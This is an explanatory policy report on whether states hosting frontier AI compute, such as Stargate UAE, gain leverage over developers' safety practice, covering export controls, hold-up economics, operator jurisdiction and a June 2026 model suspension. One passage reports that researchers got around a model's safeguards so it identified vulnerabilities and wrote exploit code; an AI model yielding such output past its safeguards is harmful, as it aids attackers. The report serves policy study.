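# Whether hosting frontier AI compute gives a junior ally leverage over AI safety practice

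## What it means to host frontier compute

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run their most capable AI models. Most of these clusters are in the United States. Some are abroad, and governments from the Persian Gulf to the Caribbean are bidding to host more, mainly because they hope for investment, jobs and access to the technology. Another hope is that a host country could press American AI companies, and the US government that backs them, to develop AI more carefully.

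Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows what hosting involves. The Emirati AI company G42 builds it, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 also pays for the buildings. G42 probably owns the chips too, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains from satellite images and company disclosures. The chips can reach Abu Dhabi only with a chip licence, meaning US government permission to export them, and reported agreements allow about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed the first 200 megawatts as due in December and the full gigawatt in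 January 2028.

### Who decides what

| Role | At Stargate UAE | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Land, power, permits, local law |
| Local builder | G42 | Construction, financing, probably the purchase of chips |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Which buyers get chips first, within US limits |
| Dominant partner | US government | Whether chips may go there, and on what conditions |
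| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Who enters, who logs in, which jobs run |
| Developer | OpenAI | How to train, test, guard and release the models |

AI safety practice falls in the last row, far from the host state's row. It consists of the testing, security, monitoring, reporting and release decisions through which a developer finds and limits the dangers of its models.

Real arrangements do not separate roles as neatly as a table does. OpenAI both tests the models and helps control access to the machines. G42 and the host state are close to being one party, since Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother. Trinidad and Tobago, which signed data-centre agreements with American companies in July 2026, has no obvious equivalent of G42. According to GZERO Media (2026), it offers natural gas for electricity and a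 good position on undersea cables.

A data centre abroad needs a US licence to obtain advanced American chips, even if the US government is not a party to the site's contract. US authority also continues after the chips are delivered. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese firms' remote use of AI chips in other countries' data centres. The states most directly concerned were Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Within days of the restriction, its government was telling data centres on its territory to follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

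So a state may host compute that it doesn't control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a firm has its headquarters from where its work happens. Swiss-based companies hold nine of the positions it records in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish government control. A state that hosts an American developer's cluster is in a situation similar to Vietnam's, since the activity is local but the firm is foreign.

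Hosting compute is also different from buying it. Abu Dhabi has another project, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An Abu Dhabi government department sponsors and owns the cloud, Oracle runs it on G42's infrastructure, and Nvidia supplies more than 4,000 chips. The government is the customer there, so it can write terms into the purchase. At Stargate UAE, the main customer is OpenAI. OpenAI and others call both kinds of project "sovereign", which can make a government that hosts compute look like one that buys it.

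### Training and inference

Developers use chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training produces the model. The chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through a network, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the error. They repeat this process, often for weeks. The developer can copy the resulting weights to another site. Inference is running the finished model for users. The chips receive a question, compute an answer from the weights, and send it back.

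Training can happen almost anywhere because no user is waiting for a response, Heather West of Eurasia Group told GZERO Media. Developers pack chips close together because the heavy data traffic runs between them, but the cluster can be far from the model's users. It needs electricity, and soon. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that the date of first operation mattered more than power prices, taxes or tariffs. For a US site, a year's delay cost $543 million over the life of the project, while doubling electricity prices cost $441 million. The paper estimated that getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE (before any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.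 It describes the model's conclusions as tentative, and 100 megawatts is below the scale of today's largest training sites, but the ordering of the factors is probably more reliable than any single dollar figure.

Inference works better near users because each request has to travel there and back, though how much better depends on the use. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the site a potential service radius of 2,000 miles, which takes in up to half the world's population. Light in optical fibre covers that distance and returns in about a thirtieth of a second, and real routes take somewhat longer. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but it would matter more in a spoken conversation or for a program that makes hundreds of short calls one after another. Rules about where data may go can matter as much as speed. Abu Dhabi's own cloud, for example, is partly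 meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. Shortages in neighbouring countries also play a part, and some Malaysian sites serve Singapore, which is short of land and power.

The same chips can often handle both training and inference, so labelling a data centre as one or the other says little about how it will be used. Public descriptions of Stargate UAE lean towards inference, with quick responses promised in the official launch account and OpenAI describing a region to serve. This matters for safety because, if a host has only inference, the developer has already trained the model elsewhere and may well have finished most of its testing there before the weights arrive.

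### Where the compute is

Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026). The American share is rising, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing the same research, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI can estimate these shares from customs records because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. It also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia into China, so some apparent hosting in third countries may be transit.

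Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, and the five biggest by power are all in the United States, from SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts down to a Microsoft site in Atlanta at 636. Among the foreign sites, it highlights two in southern Malaysia, Nusajaya and Kempas. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of global AI compute, so it could have missed sizeable clusters abroad.

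Several of Washington's closest allies host little AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less computing power than the single campus Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster operating when their paper came out in June 2026.

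Hosting is fairly common if the term includes ordinary cloud computing, but hosting at the frontier is rare. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that cloud companies offered computing to the public from sites in 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips used for AI. They sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

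A host's bargaining position depends partly on scale. Stargate UAE would be very large by today's standards, but its share of the world's AI compute could shrink quickly. Epoch AI projects that the finished site will have computing power equal to about two million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 12% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI (2026) put at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. But the total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and after two more years at that pace the finished site would account for about 1%.

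### What a host might want

A host that cares about AI safety could ask for three kinds of things, and incident reporting can serve as an example of each.

A safety commitment is a promise by the developer or the US government. OpenAI might promise, for instance, to tell the host within three days if a model running on its territory helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. An audit right is an agreed power to inspect records, systems or staff and report the findings. With one, the host's inspectors could read the incident log themselves instead of relying on the company's claim that it was empty. A say in governance is a share in decisions. The host might have a vote in the body that defines reportable incidents, or a vote on whether the developer must suspend a model after one.

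These examples are invented, but published proposals come close to them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to run joint safety research and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting, and any state that helped draft those standards would have a say in governance. Gomes argues for an international institution that would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, and lists audit and reporting obligations among the tools against large-scale covert use of models. Neither proposal makes these measures a condition of hosting. OpenAI announced something different for the UAE, mainly nationwide access to ChatGPT and help using AI across government and industry.

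The distinctions matter because some concessions are much harder for the other side to make than others. A developer can easily promise to do what it already does. Letting a foreign government's inspectors near its most valuable secrets is a much bigger step, and the US government might forbid it even if the company agreed. Giving the foreign government a vote over a model's release would affect the developer's core business.

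### Leverage and the outside option

Leverage is the ability to get a concession that the other side would not otherwise make, because refusing would leave it worse off than agreeing. How much worse off depends on its outside option, the best result it can get if the bargain fails. For example, a tenant with a second flat lined up can refuse a rent increase more easily than a tenant with nowhere else to go.

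The Carnegie model gives rough numbers for this. Suppose a developer wants a 100-megawatt site and its next-best location would come online six months later. That delay would cost about $353 million over the life of a US data centre. The host could ask for anything the developer valued at less than that sum, and the developer would still do better to agree than to leave. If the next-best site would be ready just as soon and is as good in other respects, the host has no leverage. The dollar figures are only illustrative for a site abroad. They also leave out the value a developer puts on keeping inspectors away from its models, which could easily exceed the cost of delay.

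The host has an outside option too, but it may be poor. If the American company leaves, the host loses the investment and perhaps its supply of chips. It could turn to China, which is also building data centres abroad, including in Kenya and Indonesia. But Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told GZERO Media that countries find it harder, politically and technically, to switch to Chinese alternatives once they have built on American AI. A host's threat to walk away is less believable when its alternatives are weaker. This is the usual position of a junior ally, meaning a host much weaker than its partner and reliant on it for security, technology or both.

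Whether hosting frontier compute can still win a junior ally a safety commitment, an audit right or a say in governance is disputed. This report first describes three views, which are that hosting gives a state real leverage, that control stays with the dominant partner wherever the machines are, and that influence over AI safety comes from markets and expertise. It then covers the evidence in dispute, which comes from military bases, secret sites, supply-chain chokepoints and the compute agreements signed so far.

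## The case that hosting gives a state real leverage

Some Americans think hosting gives a state leverage and see that as a danger. The Brookings paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of the US AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. A host could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the high cost of relocation would keep the United States from escaping it quickly.

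Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but calls the comparison imperfect and doubts that AI data centres will ever become so concentrated. It worries more that training clusters, which are slow and expensive to rebuild, could end up in a few foreign countries that Washington would then have to defend. That hasn't happened, since most new AI compute still goes to the United States. The project's later papers are supposed to assess how likely such a dependency is.

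Some of a host's leverage comes from its ordinary legal powers. Brookings points out that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a government can tax a data centre on its soil, insist on local partners and decide where data must stay. They also think a government can more easily inspect a company that has sunk capital into the country than one that serves it from another continent. They conclude that states hosting the infrastructure for training and running a model will have "a substantial say" over which safety evaluations it must pass, although the developers' home countries will have the first claim. This is the strongest statement of the view for AI safety, but they cite no host that has influenced safety evaluations in this way. Their prediction depends heavily on the idea that sunk capital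 weakens a company's position.

### How sunk money shifts the terms

Suppose a company wants to build a bottling plant, and several towns compete for it. The company agrees a price for water with one town and builds there. A year later, the town doubles the price. The company can't move the plant, so it will accept any increase that costs less than building again somewhere else. Economists call this hold-up.

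A contract can protect one company from another, because a court will enforce it. It offers less protection against a government, which can change its tax law or planning rules.

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in mining and oil, which he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a mine starts out weak. It lacks capital and skills, nobody knows how much ore there is, and the company can dig in another country. So the company gets low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is producing, the company has spent its money, the risk has passed and local staff know how to run it. The original terms now look too generous, and the government reopens them, perhaps by raising taxes or demanding a share of ownership.

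Vernon's pattern fits mines better than industries whose technology keeps changing, where the host goes on needing something that only the company can supply. A data centre resembles both. The building, cooling and power connection are as immovable as a mine, but the chips go out of date within a few years, and the replacements have to come from abroad.

Companies also anticipate hold-up. A developer that expects a host to reopen the terms can demand a subsidy in advance, get a local firm to put up the money, or build in stages and threaten to cancel the later ones. Stargate UAE has two of these protections: staged construction and a local firm, G42, that probably pays most of the cost. So OpenAI could be the one to reopen the terms. If it left, it would lose computing capacity, but G42 would be left with empty buildings and a large stock of chips to rent out, and Washington would probably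 want a say in who rented them.

### The bargain in numbers

The Carnegie model estimates that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt US site would cost $543 million, about 5.5% of the roughly $10 billion the site is worth over its life. The site would bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost.

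Suppose a host can get such a site running a year before the developer's next-best location. Before construction begins, the developer would then concede at most $543 million. The two sides could settle well below that, because the host also loses something if the talks fail.

To see what happens to the ceiling later, suppose the developer pays the full cost of the centre, an illustrative $4 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of capital spending. At that share, the equipment costs $3.2 billion, and the building, power and cooling cost $800 million.

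| Stage | What the developer loses by leaving | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | A year's head start | $543 million |
| Building finished, chips not yet installed | A second building ($800 million) and 18 months' delay ($877 million) | About $1.7 billion |
| Chips installed, host won't release them | The same, plus new chips ($3.2 billion) | About $4.9 billion |
| Chips worn out after four years, another site ready | The remaining value of the building | About $0.6 billion |

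The ceiling triples once the building is finished. The developer can't recover its $800 million, and if it leaves, it must spend that much again and wait for the new site. An 18-month wait is probably optimistic, since 24 months is usual in the United States. If the host also keeps the chips, the ceiling nearly triples again. But a host that seized American chips could hardly expect to receive more, so the $4.9 billion matters mainly as a threat.

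After that, the host's position weakens with time. Operators replace chips every three to six years, and the table uses four. The developer must then decide where to put another $3.2 billion of equipment. Because it has known the date for years, it can prepare a new site in advance and avoid the delay. If it moves, it would lose only the building's remaining value, about $600 million if buildings last 15 years. The host would be left with a hall full of old chips and would need both a willing developer and a new chip licence to refill it.

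So the host has the most leverage from the day the chips arrive until the developer would have to start preparing a replacement site, about two years in this example. A developer might make a safety commitment under pressure during that time, but the host couldn't count on it to outlast the chips. The share of the investment that can't be moved is also shrinking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect computing equipment, which can be moved, to reach 84% of capital spending with Nvidia's next generation of chips.

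The assumption of a year's head start is also generous. In the model, the UAE is only two months faster than the United States, and a site there is worth about 3.5% more, or some $350 million per 100 megawatts. Those figures exclude the effects of the war with Iran. A short war that delayed construction by six months would leave the Emirati site worth 1.7% less than the American one, and a longer war 7.8% less. In either case, a developer choosing between the two countries would have no reason to concede anything.

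But developers usually build in as many places as they can instead of choosing between two countries, so the alternative to Abu Dhabi is the best site they aren't already using, which could be much slower to bring online. Brookings lists several things that could make American sites scarcer, including long waits for grid connections, shortages of equipment and county bans on new data centres. The scarcer those sites become, the more a developer would concede for a fast site abroad.

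Hosts have some control over how quickly data centres can be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments able to shorten approval times will have a lot of freedom in bargaining with developers. Chatham House, a London think tank, says energy may give middle powers (roughly, advanced economies other than the United States and China) more leverage than any other AI input. Based on the model, this seems mainly true of electricity that is available soon. India has offered data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. A host that grants a tax break that large and asks for nothing in return gives away about as much as a year's head start is worth.

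### Switching off supply

A host could also put pressure on the whole market instead of a single developer. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case for this in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (2026). He argues that a group of states able to take 10% of the world's inference compute offline could push up prices everywhere, even if the group had been using most of that compute itself, because its own users would then have to compete for what was left. Leicht compares such states with the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, some of which have gained a lot of influence from single-digit shares of world supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same comparison, but they thank Leicht in their acknowledgements, so the two arguments are probably not independent.

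In some ways, compute would be a better weapon than oil. Nobody can stockpile answers from an AI model, so a cut in supply would hurt immediately. A host could also avoid openly breaking a contract by blaming energy shortages or necessary repairs, as oil exporters have.

The difficulty is that few hosts are likely to have enough compute. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) took about 5% of world supply as a rough threshold for leverage, because that was the share of a major oil power in the 2010s. Almost no middle power was on course to reach it. The UAE might reach 5% to 10% if everything went well, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects would together reach perhaps 2%. Any such share would also shrink quickly as world compute grew, unless the host kept building. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports Leicht's view that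 no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. So the threat would need a bloc of hosts that doesn't exist yet.

Even a large bloc might find it hard to use the threat of a shutdown for AI safety. Switching off a tenth of the world's inference would cost the hosts revenue, interrupt their own services and put their future chip supply at risk. A government might do that if it faced a military crisis or a complete loss of access to AI, but it's hard to believe that one would do it because a developer had been slow to report an incident.

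The threat may make no sense for a close ally. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a strategy for Australia, calls it "incoherent" because American trust is what makes Australia's assets valuable to the United States. Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead recommends "cooperative leverage", or becoming so useful that Washington wouldn't want to lose the ally. The asset has to be essential, hard to replace and scarce. Australia's data centres aren't scarce, at least for inference. US cloud companies have announced about $16.5 billion of investment there, against $18.1 billion in Japan and $36.2 billion in India.

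Merchant thinks training could be different because training clusters are so large and so expensive to replace that the first ally to host them could keep its position for decades. In the worked example, though, most of the money goes into chips that wear out in a few years, which is a reason for doubt, although a large power supply would last longer. Merchant also says the United States would need confidence that the host wouldn't use its jurisdiction over the infrastructure against American interests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to influence safety evaluations partly because they have that jurisdiction. An ally that won the training clusters by promising not to use it against American interests might find it hard to impose a safety rule that Washington opposed.

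### Data centres in exchange for models

The people making this case mostly want to use the leverage to get access to frontier models, and they have reason to worry about that access. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone in response. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 came back on June 30, but only for approved US government organisations and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. Fable 5 returned the next day.

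*Cut Off* (Leicht, 2026), written a month before that episode, proposes that the host offer cheap or guaranteed energy for a data centre in exchange for a contract that commits the developer to keep supplying its best models to the host's market. If the developer breaks the contract, the host cuts the power, leaving the developer with a data centre that it has paid for and can't run. If the US government forces the developer to break it, the government has to deal with angry American companies that stand to lose their foreign investments.

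In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a country able to bring roughly a gigawatt of compute online in one to two years could probably get "access parity", meaning the same models as US commercial customers. Leicht would rather countries made such deals with developers than with Washington, which brought food-safety standards into its technology talks with Britain. Leicht said that no deal at the time of the interview traded compute for this access.

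Parity protects a host less than it might seem to. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, Americans lost access too, so Leicht doesn't think the suspension would have breached a parity clause. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three dangers for a country that imports AI: suppliers could raise prices, ration capacity, or cut the country off. Compute-for-access deals help most with rationing. A supplier with a data centre in the host country has a reason to keep serving that country when capacity is short, but this may not be enough if the US government decides that a model is too dangerous to export.

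Foreign sites might also strengthen a developer against its own government. In early 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would have shut it out of work with defence contractors. Leicht then advised developers not to keep everything in one country. Developers with large sites abroad would have some of their compute outside Washington's immediate reach, and foreign governments would have an interest in their survival.

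This is only a partial hedge. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that relocation is probably not possible, and Leicht agrees that no group of democracies could house Anthropic now. The European Union's public supercomputers have about 57,000 AI chips in total, compared with the roughly one million that Amazon is bringing online for Anthropic alone. Leicht also expects that Washington would cut a departing company off from its American compute.

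Sites abroad may strengthen a developer without making it safer. Redwood Research describes Anthropic's conflict with the government as a dispute over usage terms. In such a dispute, sites abroad could help a company keep limits on what its models do. They could equally help a company resist a safety rule its government wanted to impose. In either case, the extra leverage belongs to the developer, and the host gets a share only if it has negotiated for one.

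### Why access comes before safety

None of these compute-for-access proposals sets conditions on the developer's safety practice. Merchant would make approval of American data centres depend on commitments about capacity, continuity and pricing. Leicht wants guaranteed access to models.

One reason is that they see access as a form of safety. Leicht argues elsewhere that middle powers' protection from AI-enabled attacks depends on getting the best defensive tools from abroad. Merchant gives the example of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Australian organisations weren't in the first group to get it, and Merchant argues that no weaker model could have found and patched the same flaws. On this view, a country that used its leverage to get better incident reports and then lost access to the model would have made itself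 less safe.

Another reason is that hosts are competing for developers and don't want to put them off. Leicht advises governments to relax copyright and data-protection rules for developers that expand in their countries, so that they can train models as freely there as in the United States. Merchant wants Australia's AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national-security testing, partly because its budget is about A$7.5 million a year, compared with A$132 million for its British counterpart. Under Merchant's plan, Australia would offer model testing as a service to improve its bargaining position, rather than require it of developers in return for hosting them.

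Leicht is also sceptical of an international slowdown in frontier development, one of the most ambitious safety measures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht argues that a slowdown would benefit China, because Chinese chipmakers would keep catching up while American developers stood still. This argument doesn't apply to smaller requests such as incident reporting.

Smaller requests wouldn't have to scare developers off either. If a site's speed is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer could write incident reports for the host and still come out far ahead. The harder problem is enforcement. If a developer stops selling its newest model in the host country, customers there notice the same day, so the government knows when to threaten the power supply, but it may never find out that the developer has skipped a safety test. To trade hosting for safer AI, a government would first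 need an audit right or some other way to check what the developer was doing, which is a much more sensitive request than a place in the queue for new models.

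## The case that control stays with the partner

A host that discovered a skipped safety test would still need some way to make the developer run it, and sceptics think few hosts would have one. In their view, the host controls the land, the electricity and the local courts, while the United States controls the chips, most of the companies that run them, and the models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls access to the models "a privilege granted by the producing state", which can withdraw it within days, even from allies.

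This view is stronger for some kinds of control than for others. In each case, it depends on what the host could do by law or by force if it stopped cooperating, and on what it would still have afterwards.

### Chips

The US doesn't require export licences for advanced chips everywhere. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it hadn't issued a replacement by June 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Older requirements stayed in force. Some apply to particular countries, and another applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever its data centre is.

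Chip sales to the Gulf show how much control an export licence can give the US. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company. G42 alone had hoped for 100,000 a year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the department reportedly withheld approval until it had pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements to the sale. By July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42.

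Washington then gave up much of this control. On July 10, it moved the UAE into the same export category as its traditional allies. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered" access, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that, for AI chips, only approved entities benefit. According to Freifeld of Reuters, these include G42, its cloud business Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI.

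So a host can win concessions on chips, though it isn't clear that hosting won this one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, attributes the concession to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Two members of Congress asked whether political influence also played a role. In their letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), they note that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, bought 49% of a cryptocurrency company that two of President Trump's sons had co-founded.

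The concession also did nothing for safety. The UAE got its chips with fewer conditions, so any help it got from hosting went toward loosening a safeguard. Just Security argues that the loss of US oversight may make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

Washington can tighten the rules again, as it did elsewhere in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence. American companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. The host country would have more say over the local company, but the American one can get chips more easily.

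The rule limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips, which probably restores some of the control over Emirati sites that Washington gave up in July.

If relations broke down completely, a host could requisition the chips on its soil and use them until they wore out to run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government evaluators tested one such model, China's Kimi K3. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. This is only one kind of task, but it suggests that the host would have useful AI that was some way behind the best. The host would also lose any influence over how an American developer tested its next model.

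### Operators

A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies abroad. A data centre in Norway with an American operator is therefore subject to both Norwegian and American law. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives a government a legal basis for reaching something otherwise outside its authority.

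To find out how often the United States has such a hook, they built a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing $360 billion of investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about sovereign compute projects in each of 193 countries. Where it gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed the data by hand and stopped collecting it in the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

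| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but their projects tended to be large, so they accounted for almost half of the investment. Companies from the host country accounted for about a tenth. A government that builds a data centre at home for the sake of sovereignty may well have a foreign company running it.

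The biggest gap in the data is that some projects have no identified operator, perhaps partly because planned projects often haven't announced one. The American share of investment would be 48% if none of those operators were American and 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, the share is about 75%, which is probably a better guess than 48%, although data on Chinese projects are scarce.

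Investment value is also a rough substitute for compute, which the researchers wanted to measure. Few projects publish how many chips they use. Large buyers get discounts, wages and import costs differ between countries, and some planned investment may never happen. The data also predate the big Gulf agreements of 2025.

Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-operated share of the rest, they calculated that the US government may have jurisdiction over about 76% of world capacity. They call this an initial estimate. It is probably too low for frontier AI, since Epoch AI found that the United States has received 72% of new AI compute, compared with 54% of data-centre capacity overall.

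But a legal basis for jurisdiction doesn't guarantee control, which Richardson and colleagues say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. They say Washington would probably have to negotiate with the host, which also has a legal basis for jurisdiction because the building is on its territory.

A host could also replace the operator. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) reports that the UAE may restrict full foreign ownership in some sectors, although it allows it in economic free zones, and that foreigners from outside the Gulf can't own land in certain areas. A host could go further and order an American operator to hand the site to a local company. The host would then have a building, some staff and perhaps the chips, but the developer would have little reason to keep its models there.

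Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors, according to Just Security. That would give Washington a means of control over G42 just after it stopped requiring licences for the company's chips.

### Data, weights and passwords

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also order a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. China has comparable laws. For AI, such data could include customers' conversations with a model and their usage logs.

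The host could make a competing claim by forbidding the operator to send the logs abroad or demanding a copy, and could fine the company or arrest its staff if they refused. The operator would then have to break one country's law or the other's, and would probably obey the government that could hurt it more, which for most American companies is their own. If the host seized the storage equipment instead, it might find only encrypted files, with the keys in the United States.

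Model weights are harder to protect, because a model can't run in a data centre without a copy of its weights there. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that American developers typically keep the weights on servers in the United States and sell access over the internet. Large inference sites abroad would change that. Whoever physically holds the machines has a better chance of copying the weights, particularly with help from a national intelligence service. Encryption makes copying harder but may not prevent it.

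A host that stole a model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could switch it off from abroad. But the stolen copy would start to fall behind as soon as the developer released a better model, and the theft would probably end the host's access to new models and chips. Fear of theft can also hurt hosts that have no intention of stealing, because developers may keep their most capable models at home.

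Remote administration gives the operator the most immediate control. Technicians on site replace faulty parts, but engineers elsewhere can schedule jobs, update the software and decide which accounts can log in. OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, so they presumably hold the accounts with the most access. If soldiers took over the building, the operator could revoke passwords and encryption keys and send users' requests to other sites. The host could cut the network cables to keep the operator from regaining access, but the data centre would then be useless until local engineers wiped the machines and set them up again.

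No government seems to have seized a frontier AI data centre, so nobody knows how well a seizure would work for either side. But a developer has shown how quickly it can withdraw a model worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. US officials learned of this.

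The government responded that Friday, June 12, with a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

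Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and said other companies' public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

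The order also relied on a broader reading of the law than BIS had used before. In three earlier opinions, BIS had said that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology behind it, wasn't an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated remote access to a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. If the courts agreed, Washington would need new legislation to issue another such order, and Congress was already considering a bill on remote access.

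Allies asked for exemptions. Britain spent the weekend lobbying the White House for one, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On June 16, Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates were discussing a scheme to exempt a few trusted partners. The European Union had just spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days.

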